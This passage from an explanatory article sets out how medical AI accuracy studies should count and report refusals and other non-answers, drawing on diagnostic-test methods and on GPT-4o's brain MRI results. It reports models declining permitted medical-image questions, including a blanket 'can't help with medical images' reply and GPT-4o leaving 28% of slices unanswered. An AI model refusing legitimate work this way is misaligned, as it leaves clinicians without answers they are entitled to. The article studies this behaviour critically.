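The deduction d for each rejected question matters for the entropy filter because the filter rejects so many. The strict setting withheld 372 of GPT-4o's answers, so it beats the unfiltered model only if 262k − 110 exceeds 372d. If d is half a point, the break-even penalty k rises from 0.42 to 1.13. A hospital where a radiologist reads every scan anyway could set d close to zero, but d might be large on a night shift with nobody available to read the scan, although acting on a wrong answer would also be more dangerous then.

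The harm from declining also depends on the reason the model gives. If it replies that the image is blank, a nurse can upload the file again within a minute. A reply that it can't help with medical images leaves the nurse to find a radiologist, even if the only problem was a failed upload.

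## How to report non-answers, and what diagnostic-test research already asks for

A hospital can apply its own penalty for wrong answers only if a study publishes how many answers were right, wrong or missing. Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long dealt with results that are neither positive nor negative, such as a borderline blood test, a biopsy with too few cells, or a scan too blurred to read. Their ways of tabulating such results also work for a model that declines to answer.

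### Inconclusive scans for bladder cancer

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) separate invalid inconclusive results from valid ones in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*. A result is invalid if the test went wrong or nobody recorded an outcome, as when skin bacteria contaminate a urine sample. It is valid if the test worked but was neither positive nor negative, as when a scan shows a lesion that may or may not be a metastasis. Repeating the test can fix an invalid result, but a valid inconclusive result should stay the same unless the patient's condition has changed.

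Their main example is CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer.

| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Excluding the 111 inconclusive scans gives a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity that rounds to 100%. But doctors would examine the bladder directly after an inconclusive scan, just as they would after a positive one, because missing a cancer is dangerous. Counting the inconclusive scans as positive raises sensitivity to 95% but lowers specificity to 83%, and the share of positive results that turn out to be cancer falls from 99% to 58%.

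Shinkins and colleagues also describe two summary figures that account for inconclusive results. "Test yield" is the share of results that are positive or negative, here 85%. "Effectiveness" is the share of all results that are correct, here 84%, compared with 99% when the inconclusive scans are left out. These are equivalent to the answer rate and overall accuracy. Shinkins and colleagues warn that readers may skip these unfamiliar figures and look only at sensitivity and specificity, which are usually also the only figures that later reviews combine. Readers could easily skip an answer rate in a footnote too, and later reviews could leave it out.

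### Intention to diagnose

A stricter rule counts every inconclusive result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. Researchers call this an intention-to-diagnose approach. It starts from a table with three outcomes (positive, inconclusive, negative) and two disease states, like the one above.

Schütz (2013) applied the intention-to-diagnose rule to CT scans of the heart's arteries in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, a dissertation based on a 2012 BMJ paper. Only 26 of the 120 eligible studies allowed accuracy to be calculated both with and without the unreadable scans. Including those scans lowered the combined sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and the AUC from 0.99 to 0.93.

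The same table for GPT-4o's answers about brain MRI slices uses the counts that Sozer and colleagues published:

| GPT-4o's reply | Slices with a lesion | Slices without a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| "Abnormal" | 1,561 | 2,926 |
| No answer | 1,764 | 8,242 |
| "Normal" | 3,672 | 17,546 |
| Total | 6,997 | 28,714 |

On the slices it answered, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 29.8% (1,561/5,233) and its specificity was 85.7% (17,546/20,472). Including the unanswered slices in the denominators lowers these to 22.3% and 61.1%. Each new figure is the old one multiplied by the answer rate, which was 74.8% for slices with a lesion and 71.3% for the rest. The same formula gives overall accuracy when applied to all slices together.

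No clinic could end up with exactly this pair of figures. The rule treats an unanswered slice as "normal" when there is a lesion and as "abnormal" when there isn't. A clinic doesn't know which unanswered slices show a lesion, so it has to treat them all the same way.

| Treatment of the unanswered slices | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 29.8% | 85.7% |
| Intention to diagnose (worst case) | 22.3% | 61.1% |
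| All treated as abnormal | 47.5% | 61.1% |
| All treated as normal | 22.3% | 89.8% |
| All counted as right (best case) | 47.5% | 89.8% |

Suppose a clinic has a radiologist check every slice that GPT-4o calls abnormal or doesn't answer. The radiologist would check 14,493 slices, 40.6% of the total, and these would include 47.5% of the slices with a lesion. The same number of slices picked at random would include about 40.6% of the slices with a lesion, so the model would hardly help.

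Intention-to-diagnose analysis is a poor guide to how much to trust a model's answer. When GPT-4o called a slice abnormal, the slice contained a lesion 34.8% of the time. Under the worst-case rule, this figure drops to 12.3% because the 8,242 unanswered normal slices count as false alarms. A doctor who reads "abnormal" has received an answer, so 34.8% is the right figure for judging it.

### The case against intention to diagnose

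Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, argue that the rule makes tests look worse than they are. Suppose that among patients with the disease, an unreadable scan would have come out positive as often as a readable one. Then

P(positive | disease) = P(positive | disease, readable),

and leaving out the unreadable scans gives the correct sensitivity. The same reasoning applies to specificity. It holds even if unreadable scans are more common in healthy patients than in sick ones.

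They tested this on simulated data for a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%. With 10% of results missing, leaving them out gave nearly the true values, while intention to diagnose underestimated sensitivity by about 9 points and specificity by about 11. They also reanalyzed the 26 heart studies, and treating unreadable scans as missing data gave a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.5%, compared with 91.7% and 76.2% under intention to diagnose.

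The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ma and colleagues estimate how well the scan would perform if every image were readable, while intention to diagnose measures the share of patients who get a correct result. A doctor deciding whether to order the scan needs the second figure, because an unreadable scan means another test.

The simulation also can't show how poorly leaving results out works when the assumption fails, because the assumption held in every scenario. It fails slightly for GPT-4o, which answered more often on high-grade gliomas and also detected them best. Weighting GPT-4o's detection rate for each disease by that disease's share of all slices with a lesion corrects for this, and lowers its sensitivity from 29.8% to 29.1%. So leaving out the unanswered slices gives a fair estimate of GPT-4o's skill, unless they were harder than the answered slices showing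 the same disease.

A low figure under intention to diagnose may also reflect old equipment. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography* (2019) used the rule as a worst-case scenario for heart scans. In *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* (2024), a later review of the same kind of scan, nearly half of the patients had been examined on older scanners with fewer than 64 detector rows. The studies that used these scanners supplied most of the unreadable scans, which lowered the test's accuracy. A figure for GPT-4o from late 2024 has the same problem, since a newer version may decline less often without reading MRI slices any better.

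### When it is reasonable to leave results out

Shinkins and colleagues accept leaving out invalid results if they are unrelated to whether the patient has the disease. The bladder cancer study excluded five scans that had failed for technical reasons, after finding no link between the failures and cancer, and still reported how many there were and why they failed. But a failure that looks technical can depend on the disease. In one study of heart ultrasound, images were harder to interpret when the valve was heavily calcified, so dropping the unreadable ones would have excluded many of the most damaged valves from the analysis.

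They see few cases where excluding valid inconclusive results is justified. Researchers who exclude these results should also report an analysis that includes them.

If a server goes down during a model's test, the evaluator can rerun the affected questions or leave them out, because the outage didn't depend on the images. Refusals and abstentions usually do depend on the image or the question, so they should stay in the analysis. So should some failures caused by technical limits. In the Johannesburg study, Claude's limit of 100 images per request affected only patients with large scans, who may well have differed from the others. A reply that hits a token limit may have been long because the case was hard.

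GPT-4o's non-answers on MRI don't fit neatly into either category. It answered some slices on the second or third attempt, as would be expected of an invalid result, but declined others every time.

Shinkins and colleagues also cite an older method that sorts inconclusive results by how much they change the odds of disease. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the share of diseased patients who get a result divided by the share of healthy patients who get it. A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't change the odds. The ratio for the inconclusive bladder scans is 0.40, and 9% of those patients had cancer, compared with 20% overall. For GPT-4o, the ratio is 0.88 for a non-answer and 0.86 for "normal", so neither reply changes the odds of disease much.

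### What the reporting guidelines cover

STARD is a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, first published in 2003. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains the 30 items in the current version. Item 15 covers "how indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled" (the index test is the one under study), and Item 16 covers how missing data were handled. Other items call for a diagram of how many participants reached each stage, a table of test results against true disease status, and confidence intervals.

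In their explanation of item 15, Cohen and colleagues go further than the item itself and encourage authors always to report how often indeterminate results occurred and why, along with any failures to complete the test. They mention frequencies of up to 40% for some tests. The EQUATOR Network's online guide to the item, *15. Indeterminate results*, gives the same advice. But a study that drops every refusal still meets the strict requirement of item 15 if it reports this in one sentence.

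Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews of how well researchers followed the original STARD checklist and found that only 400 of 1,156 studies (35%) explicitly reported their inconclusive and missing results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted this checklist item differently.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, adapts the checklist to artificial intelligence. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows STARD-AI, lists its four revised items and 14 new ones. The item on indeterminate results is not among them. It is now item 19, but its wording is the same as in STARD 2015. One useful addition, item 40b, covers whether the system's outputs are stored and available for others to evaluate.

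The checklist doesn't mention refusals, prompts or repeated attempts by name. A careful team would report them under the item that asks for enough detail to replicate the test, but another team might not consider a refusal an "indeterminate result". In *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a copy that one research team filled in for its own study, the entry for item 19 refers to the section on data collection and labeling. This suggests the team was thinking of unclear labels rather than unclear model output.

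Newer guidelines deal specifically with language models. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)*, present 44 items agreed by a panel of mostly imaging specialists. They consider older guidelines such as STARD-AI and CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, too limited on prompts and random variation in output. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) criticizes CLAIM on similar grounds and adds that methods in radiology studies vary widely.

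REFINE calls for details of the model, the prompt and settings such as temperature. Mese and colleagues point out that models with similar names can differ in their safety layers and in how users reach them, and both can change how often a model refuses. They also describe three related guidelines:

- MI-CLEAR-LLM sets minimum requirements for studies of accuracy, with a focus on randomness, exact prompts and the way researchers accessed the model.
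- TRIPOD-LLM covers the development and evaluation of models for diagnosis and prognosis.
- CHART covers studies of health advice from chatbots, including how researchers put their questions.

Details like these help explain why a model didn't answer, but readers also need to know how many answers were missing and how the researchers scored them. Mese and colleagues' summary of REFINE's main requirements doesn't specifically mention refusals, although the requirement to monitor "failure modes" could include them. For now, a study of a medical vision-language model should follow both STARD-AI and a guideline for language models, and explicitly report non-answers as well.

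### What to report

The following list would cover the problems in the studies discussed so far.

1. The number of right answers, wrong answers and each kind of non-answer. The kinds should include refusals, abstentions, blocked or empty replies, replies cut off by a limit, unreadable replies and technical failures. Readers can then apply whichever convention suits them. They can also see what might fix the problem, since a higher token limit helps with cut-off replies but not with refusals.
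2. The answer rate, attempted accuracy and overall accuracy, with confidence intervals, side by side in the abstract. Many readers go no further than the abstract, and any one of the three figures can mislead without the others.
3. The same counts by disease status and by type of question. In the American radiology exam study, a count of declined image and text questions would have shown how much of GPT-4V's higher score came from an easier mix.
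4. The main way of scoring non-answers, chosen before the test and matched to the model's intended use. If a radiologist will read every declined image, attempted accuracy may be the main result. If nobody will, it should be overall accuracy. Choosing afterward lets researchers or vendors pick the ranking they prefer.
5. The exact prompt, the retry rule, the token limit, the model version, the test dates, and whether the researchers used an API or a public app. Each of these can change the answer rate while the model's ability to read images stays the same.
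6. For any comparison, results on the items that all the models answered, plus each model's bounds on the full set. The shared items allow a like-for-like comparison, and the bounds show whether the missing answers could reverse it.
7. A file with the correct answer, the model's full reply to every attempt, and the score for each item. No summary can anticipate every question, and a later researcher may want to classify hedged replies differently.

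Raw counts also help readers catch mistakes. Cohen and colleagues recommend publishing counts as well as percentages because errors in calculating sensitivity and specificity "are not rare". For example, readers can tell only from the counts that Claude Fable 5's accuracy on RareBench was calculated with the wrong denominator.

The model's attempted accuracy on that test was 67%, but it attempted only six questions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 90%. A reader who sees the interval is unlikely to take the 67% seriously.

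Confidence intervals for scan results need to account for the similarity between slices from the same patient. If the 35,711 slices GPT-4o was tested on were independent, the interval around its overall accuracy of 53.5% would extend about half a percentage point on either side. But the slices came from only 500 patients, and a correlation of just 0.1 between results from the same patient would make the interval almost three times as wide. Researchers can allow for this correlation by resampling whole patients instead of single slices.

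Even a correct confidence interval doesn't account for how the model would have answered the slices it skipped. GPT-4o left 28% of slices unanswered, so the bounds on its pathology accuracy are 28 points apart, far more than any sampling error here. An evaluator could narrow these bounds with little extra work by requiring the model to guess on a random sample of the unanswered slices. With 400 guesses, the evaluator would know accuracy on all the unanswered slices to within about 5 points, which would add only about 1.4 points of uncertainty to accuracy on the full set. This works only if the model gives a guess when pressed, and pressing it may change how well it answers.

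### The brain MRI study as an example

Sozer and colleagues published most of the items on the list, so their study is a useful example. The first table gives GPT-4o's counts for the pathology question by disease status and MRI sequence. The unanswered slice counts are calculated from the published totals.

| Sequence | With a lesion: right / wrong / no answer | Without a lesion: right / wrong / no answer | Answer rate | Attempted accuracy | Overall accuracy |
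|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | 643 / 860 / 263 | 4,720 / 1,501 / 1,524 | 81.2% | 69.4% | 56.4% |
| T2 | 354 / 864 / 547 | 4,334 / 554 / 2,694 | 65.3% | 76.8% | 50.2% |
| T1 | 129 / 1,167 / 469 | 5,189 / 242 / 2,147 | 72.0% | 79.1% | 56.9% |
| T1 with contrast | 435 / 781 / 485 | 3,303 / 629 / 1,877 | 68.5% | 72.6% | 49.8% |
| All | 1,561 / 3,672 / 1,764 | 17,546 / 2,926 / 8,242 | 72.0% | 74.3% | 53.5% |

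Splitting the results by disease status is essential. GPT-4o's accuracy on attempted answers was highest on T1 slices and lowest on FLAIR, but it found only 10.0% of the lesions in the T1 slices it answered, compared with 42.8% on FLAIR. It scored well on T1 mainly because it called almost everything normal. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures would choose T1, the worst sequence for finding lesions.

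The second table covers the rest of the list.

| Item | Entry for GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Model version and access | gpt-4o-2024-08-06, through the API |
| Test dates | November 20 to December 10, 2024 |
| Prompt | Printed in the paper's appendix |
| Retry rule | Up to three attempts, stopping at the first correctly formatted answer |
| Token limit and temperature | Left at the default settings |
| Kinds of non-answer | Not counted separately |
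| Main scoring rule | Wrong when comparing models, first stated in the results section |
| Bounds on pathology accuracy | 53.5% to 81.5% (calculated from the counts) |
| AUC on the 25,705 shared slices | Gemini 60.5%, Grok 57.9%, GPT-4o 57.8% |
| Replies for each slice | Additional data on reasonable request |

The main information missing is why GPT-4o didn't answer. Sozer and colleagues decided they couldn't analyze its reasons systematically, because it often gave different ones for the same slice. They could have counted reasons per attempt instead of per slice. If GPT-4o cited an ethical rule on the first attempt and an unclear image on the second, that would count as one refusal and one abstention. Counting this way would show which reason was more common, and how often each kind of reply was followed by an answer on a repeat attempt.

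Part of the image collection is confidential, but the results could still be released. A file with an anonymous number for each patient and slice, the correct answer and the three models' replies would let readers recalculate every accuracy figure without seeing the scans. The researchers would first have to check that no reply contained identifying details, such as a name the model had read from the image.

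### When only 1% or 2% of answers are missing

Much of this is unnecessary when a model answers almost everything. The gap between the lowest and highest possible accuracy equals the share of non-answers, so GPT-4o's refusal rate of 0.44% on *HealMed* could change its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An evaluator can then skip the forced guesses and the shared-item comparison, and replace the larger table with a sentence giving the number of non-answers and how they were scored. The prompt, model version and other settings still belong in the report, because repeating the test with different settings may produce many more refusals.

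Very close rankings are an exception. A model that declines 2% of questions and trails by 5 points in overall accuracy can't catch up, but one that trails by 1 point might.

The other exception is a rare disease. In a test of 1,000 scans, 50 of them showing cancer, declining 15 scans can change a model's overall accuracy by at most 1.5 points. But if all 15 show cancer, the model has given no answer for 30% of the cancer patients, and its sensitivity could be 30 points lower than its sensitivity on the answered scans. The report should therefore include how many non-answers came from patients with the disease, even when there are very few non-answers.
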